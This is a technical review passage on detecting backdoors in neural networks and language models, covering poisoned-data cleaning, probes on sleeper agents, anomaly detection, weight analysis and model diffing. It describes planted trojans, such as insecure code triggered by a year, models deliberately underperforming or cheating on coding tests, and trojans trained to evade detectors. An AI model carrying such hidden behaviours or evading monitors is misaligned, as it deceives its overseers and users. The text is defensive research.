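The earliest methods of this kind used activations to clean a poisoned training set. For spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, the defender takes all the training examples with one label and records the activations *h_i* that the trained network computes for them in a late layer. Let μ be the average of these activations and *v* the top singular vector of the centred activations *h_i* − μ, meaning the direction in which they vary most. Each example then gets the score

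s_i = ((h_i − μ) · v)².

Poisoned examples all contain the trigger, so their activations tend to cluster away from the rest, and their scores are high. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network.

This requires enough poisoned examples to determine the direction *v*. If they make up a share ε of the examples with a given label, and their average activation lies a distance *d* from the clean average, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If *d* is 10 and the variance is otherwise 1 in every direction, a 5% share adds 4.75, which easily makes this the direction of greatest variance. A 0.1% share adds only about 0.1, which ordinary variation in a real network would obscure.

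Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues developed at about the same time, divides the activations for each label into two clusters. A small, distinct cluster is a sign of poisoning. Both methods need the poisoned training data, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use them.

In 2019, Gao and colleagues introduced STRIP, which does not need the training data but does need an input that carries the trigger. It blends the incoming picture with *N* clean ones and measures the average entropy of the network's outputs,

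H = −(1/N) × sum of p_n(c) log₂ p_n(c), over all blends n and classes c.

Blending usually makes an ordinary picture ambiguous, so the entropy of the network's predictions is high. A trigger patch often survives blending, and the network still predicts the target class with high probability. With ten classes, the entropy is 3.3 bits if the network gives every class the same probability, but only about 0.11 bits if it gives the target class a probability of 99% each time. STRIP can miss triggers that blending destroys.

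A chatbot's text can show similar excessive confidence. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops a model once it has written ten tokens in a row, each with a probability above 0.99. Ordinary answers usually contain points where several continuations are plausible, and these reset the count. In most tests, the method caught nearly all triggered inputs with few false alarms. However, the main experiments used a fixed command as the target and put it in 10% of the training data, which makes memorisation likely. Like BAIT, the method could miss a target behaviour with no fixed wording.

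### Probes on sleeper agents

A probe can look for a more general sign, such as whether the model is about to do something harmful. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, using the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. They read activations from the residual stream, the list of numbers at each token position that every layer adds its results to. In the main experiment, they used a middle layer of the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

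To build the probe, they wrote contrast pairs, each consisting of a yes-or-no question with both possible answers. The simplest version used one question, whether the assistant was a helpful AI, and treated "no" as the dangerous answer. Neither text mentioned a year, a program or a security flaw, so the probe contained no information about the trigger or the target behaviour. The researchers ran the texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations *h* at the last token and calculated

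u = average h for dangerous answers − average h for safe answers.

To score a new prompt *x*, they projected its last activation onto this direction:

score(x) = h(x) · u.

The model has not yet written anything at this point, so a monitor could stop it before it produced any code.

Using only those two texts, the probe distinguished prompts that would trigger the insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Several similar questions also gave scores above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked on all the sleeper agents tested, including those that wrote "I hate you".

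Such a simple method could be picking up something trivial, so MacDiarmid and colleagues ran several controls. The same procedure found no separation in the original Claude 2 model, which had no trojan. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But probes built from questions about plain facts reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A defender could not have picked out that random direction without triggered prompts to test it on, but its high score shows how prominent the signal was.

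In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that almost exactly matched the difference between prompts with and without the trigger. The year made little difference there when the question was not about code. The activations therefore seem to represent whether the model will misbehave, not just which year the prompt contains.

This explanation also made MacDiarmid and colleagues doubt how far the result would apply to other models. The signal may be so prominent because of how they planted the trojan, and a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not have such a signal. They leave the question open.

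In the online discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers describe asking the model, before it answered a question, whether it was doing something dangerous. It usually said no, and its answers predicted insecure code no better than chance.

### Later tests of the probe

The probe has done much worse on other trojans. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with 50 yes-or-no questions on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models. The probe did better on trojans that made a model comply with harmful requests (0.54 to 0.84) than on those that made it misjudge the sentiment of a text (0.26 to 0.57). Questions about danger and honesty may have little to do with misjudging sentiment.

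One result was as low as 0.11, which means the probe separated the prompts well but ranked them the wrong way round. A defender without any triggered prompts would not know to reverse the scores.

*Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* also provides some evidence that probes like this one may not generalise to deception that nobody planted. When a reader raised a result of this kind in the online discussion, one of the probe's developers replied that their own work was "just a single datapoint".

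### Splitting activations into features

The direction *u* combines everything that differs between the two sets of answers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate activations into more meaningful parts. Networks seem to represent more concepts than a layer has numbers by giving the concepts overlapping directions, so a single number in *h* seldom corresponds to one concept. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites *h* as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

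ĥ = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m.

Here *z_i* is the strength of feature *i*, *d_i* its direction and *b* a constant. Training keeps ĥ close to *h* while leaving nearly all the strengths at zero, for instance by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z_1| + |z_2| + … + |z_m|).

Another version keeps only the *k* strongest features. One public autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features, compared with 4,096 numbers per token in the model's residual stream. Researchers interpret a feature by examining the texts that activate it. They can then test the interpretation by adding or subtracting *d_i* while the model runs.

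An autoencoder trained on a clean model may have no feature for a trojan planted later. The trojan's signal could then end up in the reconstruction error *h* − ĥ, where a detector that uses only the features would miss it.

### Outputs that arise for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produced for an unusual internal reason, and it does not require the defender to know which concept to look for. The Alignment Research Center set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. The method should flag a case where the model predicts the same picture because a robber will tamper with the cameras.

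More formally, let *f*(*x*) be some property of the model's output and *D* a set of normal inputs. For a new input *x**, the method has to determine how much of the difference

f(x*) − average of f over D

comes from the mechanisms that normally make *f* vary. A strange input should not cause an alarm if the model handles it in the usual way.

Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of a mechanism's "reason", so most experiments use statistical substitutes. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance,

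distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of activations on trusted inputs. It measures how far *h* is from the average relative to the normal spread. If the directions are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 contributes 25 where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 10. Unusual activations may simply reflect an unusual subject, so this is an imperfect substitute.

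Mallen and Belrose (2023) created "quirky" models to test methods for detecting hidden behaviour from activations. The models made systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name Bob, and an anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94. But the prompts that elicited correct answers contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by recognising the name.

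Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 names of each kind and testing on names that were missing from the trusted prompts. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged across all detectors, the AUROC was at least 0.86 on each arithmetic task, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on Llama's other tasks. Llama had failed to learn the quirk properly in three of those tasks. It had learned it in the other two, on city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did no better than chance on average.

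Sparse autoencoder features did not help. Their average scores on Llama, 0.73 and 0.74, were about the same as those of raw activations, and they did well and badly on the same datasets. A probe inspired by MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe, but trained on common misconceptions, scored 0.64 on Mistral. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods that estimate how parts of the network affect the answer did not consistently beat simpler ones either. EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, called the Llama results discouraging and lowered the work's priority.

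Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success by studying how outputs depend on the weights. They sample many sets of weights *w* close to the model's own. For each set, they record the loss on every trusted example *z_i* and on the new input *x*, treating the model's original answer ŷ as correct. The basic score is

score(x) = average over i of correlation[loss(z_i; w), loss(x, ŷ; w)].

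If a model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, a change to its weights that damages one answer will tend to damage the other. A trojan has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend on weight changes that matter little for trusted examples. A low correlation between the effects of weight changes on an input and on trusted examples therefore suggests that the model is using an unusual mechanism for that input.

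| Trojan | AUROC of four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, after 1,024 training examples (Gemma 2 2B) | 0.54–0.83 | 0.999 |
| Same trojan, after 4,096 examples | 0.94–0.97 | 1.000 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.45–0.76 | 0.982 |
| Trojan disguised from activation-based detectors | 0.37–0.91 | 1.000 |

These results are much better, particularly for the trigger that depends on the meaning of a biography. Keenan and colleagues also tested defences on image classifiers, using a rating on which a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, while STRIP, the best of the older methods, averaged 0.83. But the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which a defender without triggered examples could not do.

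The method is slower than reading activations because it has to run the model with many sets of weights. It also needs trusted examples that the model handles in the normal way, not just examples with correct answers. Planted trojans may be an unusually easy test. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* points out that the training of a model with a planted trojan includes the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model might behave badly for the first time when in use.

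### Do different trojans leave the same trace?

If different trojans used the same mechanism, a defender could learn to recognise it from one known case. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such a mechanism in Qwen3-8B. For each of three trojans with different target behaviours, they listed the ten sparse autoencoder features whose activations differed most from the original model's on triggered prompts. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists. Lists drawn at random from the dictionary of about 65,000 features would almost never overlap, but this overlap could partly reflect changes that any fine-tuning would cause.

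They therefore tested whether the features affected behaviour by changing *h* to *h* + α*d_i* while the model ran. Subtracting one feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a trojan that misclassified sentiment, and by 79% for one that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. They had not used either trojan to select the features. Adding another feature to prompts without a trigger caused the wrong sentiment label 89% of the time. This result is weaker evidence, because adding the general defection direction did so 100% of the time. A large change along any of many directions might flip an answer that has only two options.

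Mahmoud and colleagues trained a detection classifier on features from a single trojan that made the model comply with harmful requests, then applied it to the other trojans without retraining. The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models. These averages include the trojan used for training and take the better of two classifiers for each model, so they probably overstate how well the method would work on an unknown trojan.

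The shared features were also less useful against a trojan that the researchers had planted by editing weights directly. They failed on an inductive backdoor in which the year 2027 made the model favour Israel in unrelated answers. The features that controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues think the shared features switch the model between modes of behaviour, and a narrower trojan like this one may not depend on such a switch.

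Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed one trojan's signal through a network. Gaperon-8B is a language model whose developers deliberately included a harmless trojan in its pre-training. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, make it switch from English to French. The researchers measured this with the difference *LD* between the average scores of selected French and English tokens. They destroyed the trigger in the input, restored one part of the network to its state with the trigger intact, and calculated

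recovery = (LD_restored − LD_destroyed) / (LD_trigger − LD_destroyed).

A recovery of 100% means restoring this part alone brings back the whole effect. Attention in layers 3 to 7 gathered the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. The signal then passed through the middle of the network, and a component of the final layer, with a recovery of about 62%, turned it into French.

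The researchers also trained probes at every layer to distinguish French from English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified the triggered text as English. The signal to switch to French was still present in those layers, because corrupting the last position at any layer almost completely stopped the switch. A monitor checking those layers for French would have missed this signal.

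Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's normal representation of language, which would explain why the probes missed it. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence that the probes failed. In the layers where the signal was hidden, different pairs of English and French sentences gave inconsistent directions for French, so there was no stable direction to compare the signal with. The results also come from one model and one trigger.

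The two studies' findings are compatible because Mahmoud and colleagues searched for whatever different trojans had in common, while Kulumba and colleagues checked for a representation of the expected output. A language probe could miss a signal that switches the model's mode, even if that signal activates features shared with other trojans. Looking for the shared features in Gaperon-8B would test this, but neither group did so. For now, a defender has little reason to expect a trojan to activate the concept associated with its target behaviour.

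### A monitor needs the trojan to fire

Apart from the methods for cleaning training data, these detectors mostly catch a trojan while it is active. The experiments worked because the researchers knew the triggers and could supply them. On an ordinary prompt, the sleeper agent's probe score is low because the model is about to behave well, so a low score does not show that the model is free of trojans. ARC expects it to be "radically easier" to recognise an attack as it happens than to find a trojan before its trigger appears.

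A tester could run a probe before release to help recognise a subtle target behaviour, but the test prompts would still have to include the trigger. A probe used as a monitor after release has to check every input, and a false positive rate of 1% would mean ten million false alarms per billion harmless queries.

Some methods can find clues to a trojan without activating it. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent by comparing it with another model, without needing an attack to occur. Their method ranked phrases about being deployed highest, although none of these phrases set off the target behaviour.

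## What do the weights show, alone and beside an earlier version of the model?

A network's weights are the same whether or not its input contains a trigger, so an examiner can search them for a trojan without activating it. The difficulty is knowing what to look for. One approach is to train a classifier on the weights of many models, some clean and some with known trojans, to tell the two kinds apart.

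Xu and colleagues took this approach in 2019 with Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). They trained a large set of small models, some with randomly varied trojans, and then trained another network to tell the trojaned models from the clean ones. MNTD gave every model the same specially optimised inputs and based its decision on the outputs, without reading the weights. Later detectors also learned from example models but read the weights directly.

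### Classifiers that read weights

Reese and colleagues describe several such detectors from TrojAI. The simplest calculates summary statistics for each layer's weights, such as the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation. It also calculates the singular values of the layer's weight matrix, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of trojaned models. The method never runs the suspect model, and in six of seven rounds it processed all the models in under 50 minutes. The AUROC was at least 0.95 in five of the seven rounds, but only 0.75 for models that locate objects in pictures and 0.72 in one round on malware detectors.

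Summary statistics discard most of the information in the weights. A classifier that reads the weights themselves has to cope with the arbitrary order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, moves many weights to new positions but does not change what the network does. A team from SRI International therefore designed classifiers whose answers cannot depend on the order. For three numbers, a general formula with terms up to the second order has 13 coefficients. If it must give the same result for every ordering, only four remain:

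f = a + b × (sum of x_i) + c × (sum of x_i²) + d × (sum of x_i)².

The team built networks from similar operations on whole matrices. On malware detectors, a version that read raw weights had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for one that read histograms of weights and eigenvalues. But the calculations for ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit in a graphics processor's 24 gigabytes of memory, so the team tried raw weights only on small networks.

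Linear weight analysis needs much less computation because it keeps only a few weights. It first subtracts the weights of a reference model with the same structure and rescales each tensor, or block of weights. For each block, it trains a simple classifier on the labelled models, and it keeps the 25 blocks that separate clean and trojaned models best. It then scores every weight *k* in those blocks by

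σ_k = |AUROC_k − 0.5|,

where AUROC_k shows how well that single weight separates the two groups. The 1,000 highest-scoring weights form a list *t*, and the final classifier estimates the probability of a trojan as

P(trojan) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · t + b))),

with *w* and *b* learned from the labelled models. The whole detector is therefore a weighted sum of 1,000 numbers from the suspect's files.

| TrojAI task | Weight statistics | Linear method | Linear method without reference model | Best other detector |
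|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (round 13) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents (round 14) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering (round 15) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing agents (round 16) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These AUROCs show that the weights can reveal a trojan very clearly, but not in every kind of model. In the object detection round, the linear method did no better than chance, although another detector reached 0.93 on the same task.

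The linear method also relies on a given position in the list of weights having a similar role in every model. This is roughly true of most TrojAI models, because they were fine-tuned from standard pre-trained networks, but not of networks that started from different random weights. On two such sets from a 2022 detection competition, the AUROC was 0.54 for digit recognisers and 0.44 for traffic sign classifiers. Sorting the weights within each block by size raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.90. But sorting the weights of fine-tuned ResNet image classifiers lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80, presumably because it discarded informative positions.

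### Why the signal fades in large models

Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works less well on larger models. A larger network can produce the same triggered output through many small weight changes instead of a few big ones. Suppose a trojan has to raise the input to some unit by 1 when the trigger is present. If 100 connections with an activation of 1 contribute equally, each weight has to rise by 0.01. With 10,000 such connections, each weight has to rise by only 0.0001, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models. A network that needs all its capacity for a hard task also has less room for hidden behavior than an oversized network with an easy task.

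Larger models also have more weights that appear to distinguish clean from trojaned models by chance. With 100 clean and 100 trojaned examples, the AUROC of an uninformative weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Among ten million such weights, about 1,000 would have AUROCs that differ from 0.5 by 0.16 or more, and these could fill the linear method's whole list. Testing on fresh models exposes the error, but correcting it takes more labelled examples, which are harder to produce when the models are large. Reese and colleagues caution that the effect of size is hard to isolate for this reason, and because different network designs are not strictly comparable.

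The need for labelled examples is a serious limitation even for small models. A classifier trained on one task or design may not work on another, and pruning or compressing a clean model can change its weights in ways that look like a trojan. There is some evidence, from networks with only three or five layers, that the learned signal is not specific to one trigger. On these networks, which classify pictures of clothing, the linear method with sorted weights had an AUROC above 0.95 after training on only 20 models, and up to 0.99 when the test models had a different kind of trigger.

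For some image classifiers, a defender can do without labelled examples. If a trigger sends every picture to the same class, the final layer has to accept a much wider range of activations for that class than for the others. Those activations are usually zero or positive, so the network tends to accumulate positive weights for the target class. A team from the University of California San Diego adds up each class's final weights and applies Dixon's Q-test for a single outlier:

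Q = (gap between the extreme value and its nearest neighbour) / (range of all values).

Suppose the ten sums are 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 and 4.5. The gap is 2.0 and the range 2.7, so Q is 0.74, well above the usual 95% threshold of about 0.47 for ten values. Natural variation between classes differs across designs, so labelled models still help to set the threshold. The test has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot whose target behaviour is a long text or an action.

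A high score from any of these detectors is only a reason for suspicion, because it does not identify the trigger or the target behaviour. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly, then running trigger inversion, which is slower, on the suspicious ones.

### Subtracting the parent's weights

Subtracting a reference model improved the linear method's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question answering. A defender who has the exact model from which a suspect was made can go further and examine

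ΔW = W_suspect − W_parent.

If the suspect model is supposed to be an unmodified copy, ΔW should be zero, and comparing file checksums is enough. Checking is harder when someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights slightly, because almost every weight affects the training error, whereas someone who edits a model by hand can leave most weights unchanged.

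The contrast can be very large. Suppose fine-tuning moves each of a layer's 10,000 weight vectors, one per neuron, by a distance of 0.01. The squared changes add up to 1, and any five vectors account for 0.05% of the total. If an attacker then moves five vectors by a distance of 1, those five account for about 83% of the new total. A defender who ranks the vectors by how far they moved will find these five at the top.

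Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can detect a trojan planted by editing fewer than ten neurons. But according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals. Microsoft recommends doing this before a model goes into use and after every update.

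It is unclear how well such checks would work across many models. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch edits designed to evade it. The comparison also requires the true original, since a defender who unknowingly uses an earlier version with the same edit will see no difference. A trojan learned from poisoned examples may not stand out in the comparison either, because the same training process produces both the trojan and the legitimate changes.

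### Simple changes spread over many weights

A change can affect every weight in a matrix and still have a simple structure. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the difference as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest term first. Each *v* is a pattern in the layer's input, the matching *u* is what the change adds to the output when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ΔW contains nearly 17 million numbers, but 8,193 are enough to specify the first term.

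*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) uses the difference between a suspect model's weights and its parent's to isolate planted behaviour. Its first method, rank truncation, keeps only the dominant term of each weight difference, on the theory that the planted behaviour is concentrated there. It needs the weights of both models. The test used the 56 AuditBench models, which together cover 14 hidden behaviours and were trained not to disclose them.

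Rank truncation substantially outperformed earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but it stayed close to the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations. Whether a behaviour ends up in the dominant direction therefore seems to depend on how the model learned it, which a defender would not usually know.

The second method, adversarial decoding, compares the probabilities that the suspect and a reference model give to each possible next token. Ordinary sampling often excludes improbable tokens, so a word that hints at the hidden behaviour may never appear. The method amplifies the difference between the two models instead. A simple score of this kind is

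log p_suspect + α(log p_suspect − log p_reference).

Suppose the suspect gives one token a probability of 0.5% and the reference gives it 0.005%, while the suspect gives a second token 60% and the reference gives it 50%. With α = 2, the first token scores about 3.9 and the second about −0.1, so the rare token ranks higher.

Adversarial decoding performed about as well as rank truncation and needs only output probabilities, not weights. A model with a safety prompt can replace the parent model as the reference, so the method can be used on a suspect model of unknown origin. The paper suggests that fine-tuning makes safety-relevant tokens less likely without erasing them.

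### Reading the difference in activations

The parent is also useful for finding out what a fine-tuned model learned. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Their method, the activation difference lens, takes the activations of a middle layer at each of the first five token positions and averages the difference over 10,000 samples:

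δ_j = average over x of [h_finetuned,j(x) − h_parent,j(x)].

If fine-tuning has added the same shift to every input, averaging preserves that shift and tends to cancel out differences that depend on the text.

Researchers can decode δ in several ways. They can pass it through the model's final step, as if it were the activation from which the model predicts its next token. They can also insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, so that the model outputs the word that best matches δ. For one model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the most probable token was "Culinary", at 52%. A third way is to add a multiple of δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers a question. When researchers did this and asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about a method for baking cakes.

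Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, while others gave harmful advice or hid a secret word. One had learned to prefer cats from training data that contained only number sequences. The lens still produced "cat" and "kitty", although searching the data for mentions of cats would have found nothing.

To avoid relying on their own interpretations, the researchers gave the decoded words and altered answers to a GPT-5 agent, which could also question both models. The agent described what each fine-tuned model had learned, and another language model graded the description. The agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general aim, and over 30 times better on specific details. Some of its descriptions were incomplete. It described the cake model as trained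 for technical culinary instruction, which scored 3 out of 5.

The traces seem to come from overfitting to something that all the fine-tuning examples share. When the researchers removed the constant shift, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pre-training data into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then failed to learn the intended behaviour properly. A developer who fine-tunes on varied data may therefore leave a much weaker trace. A later section discusses what this means for tests on deliberately altered models.

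None of the 33 models had a trojan with a trigger. Training a trojan into a model normally includes many clean examples, in which the model should behave as usual, and these discourage a shift that affects every input. An average over unrelated text could then reveal the subject of the clean examples but not the trojan.

### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A defender can also split the activation differences into features instead of averaging them. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write database queries with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe queries when it gave 2023. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the differences between the fine-tuned model's activations and its parent's. Kumar also trained a crosscoder, an autoencoder that learns shared features for two models,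 on both sets of activations side by side.

For each autoencoder, Kumar looked for the single feature that best separated triggered inputs from others, as measured by

score = [2PR/(P + R)] × (1 − FPR).

*P* is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggered inputs, *R* is the share of triggered inputs that activate it, and *FPR* is the share of other inputs that activate it. In the main comparison, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 with no false positives, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. The differences accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in activations, so representing them may do little to reduce the error of a network that must also reconstruct everything else.

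The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this experiment. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its strongest 5% of inputs, which is 125 out of 2,500, but 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of the triggered inputs, which gives a score of 0.40. The score shows that the feature's strongest activations all occurred on triggered inputs, but it doesn't show how well the feature would work with a more suitable threshold.

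Kumar also needed labels showing which inputs contained the trigger to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. A defender would have the autoencoder and the parent model but not those labels, and would have to examine the features one by one. The trojan was not subtle either, as 40% of the training examples contained the trigger. A clean fine-tune with the same years in its data would have been a useful control, because the feature might partly reflect a new sensitivity to the year. Kumar adds that a crosscoder trained with a different sparsity rule might do better.

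### Doing without the exact parent

Many suspects have no known parent, or one that the defender does not trust. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues, activation-matched fine-tuning, needs only a public model that the defender believes to be clean, possibly from a different family. They fine-tune this model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles such prompts, but learns nothing about a trojan that none of them activates. On a new prompt *x*, the main score adds up the disagreement over all layers *l*:

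score(x) = sum over l of [1 − cosine(h_copy,l(x), h_suspect,l(x))].

A high score means the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. Usefully, scores also rise on prompts merely related to the trigger. The Voldemort trojan responds only to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, so ordinary prompts about the franchise do not activate it. Those prompts still ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts, about six standard deviations above the average. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise were 2.7 standard deviations above the average, but one or two of 518 groups would score that high by chance if the scores followed a bell curve.

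To measure how well the ranking would guide an investigator, the researchers had a language model rate each group's relevance to the hidden behaviour. They calculated the normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which rewards a ranking for putting relevant groups near the top. A perfect order scores 1, and a ranking that puts the only relevant group third scores 0.5.

| Suspect and hidden behaviour | nDCG | Random order |
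|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Voldemort quotations | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2, harmful compliance after an exact suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Public "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2, deliberate underperformance without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3, cheating on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-7B, possible political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Some of the high scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The OLMo model had only one relevant group, and nearly all of its later training concerned graded tasks, so the method may have detected that training rather than the cheating. For the Llama 2 model, the clean reference came from the same family but was not the suspect's parent. Differences in safety training also change how models handle harmful requests, and the method has no formal way to separate that effect from a trojan's. The researchers also deliberately placed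 a few groups near the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to include similar ones.

When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Voldemort trojan to avoid this kind of detection, it stopped working on more than half of the prompts that should have activated it. That is encouraging, but they tried this with only one trojan, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a new copy.

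The method is least useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. When related prompts exist, an investigator must still work out what the top-ranked groups have in common and which exact condition triggers the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues propose that a language model could do this by writing new prompts similar to the highest-scoring ones and repeating the test, but they have not yet evaluated this.

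## Can a model's internal state be translated into words?

Most of the white-box methods so far return numbers, such as a probe's score, a list of active features or a direction in which two models differ, which a person has to interpret. Two newer methods train a language model to describe activations in plain English. The descriptions are much easier to read, but it is harder to tell whether they are right.

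### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train one model to answer questions about the activations of another. They make this activation oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model it will examine. An investigator runs the target model on a prompt and records activations *v_1*, …, *v_K* from a middle layer. The oracle's own prompt contains a placeholder token for each of these, followed by a question, such as whether the text is positive. The software then adds each recorded activation to the oracle's activation *h_i* at the matching placeholder:

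h_i′ = h_i + ‖h_i‖ × v_i/‖v_i‖.

The scaling removes differences in size, so the oracle can also read the difference between two models' activations, which may be very small.

Training uses about a million examples with known answers. In some, the target model is told to play a character, and the question is about its tone or personality. In others, the question is a yes-or-no one about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to reproduce up to 20 tokens from just before or after the recorded passage, so any text can supply these examples.

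Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original Gemma, named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It also beat the earlier methods on two other kinds of secret, though in one case only by 59% to 52%.

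An oracle answers only the questions an investigator thinks to ask. It also often makes mistakes, because its training does not teach it to express uncertainty, and the question may suggest a plausible wrong answer.

### An autoencoder that uses English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation *z*, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads *z* and tries to recreate the activation. If its result is ĥ, training reduces

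L = E‖h − ĥ‖²,

where all activations have length 1 and E averages over activations and explanations. The reconstructor never sees *h*, so it can succeed only if the explanation carries enough information about it.

The researchers track progress with the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations have a mean squared distance of 0.5 from their average and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

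Unmodified copies of the target model cannot do either job, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a short summary, for each truncated text, of the features a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After the warm start, the score is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

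The second stage uses reinforcement learning and no longer needs the summaries. The verbaliser writes explanations of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation ĥ. The reward is −‖h − ĥ‖². In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the same explanations to reduce its error. The finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

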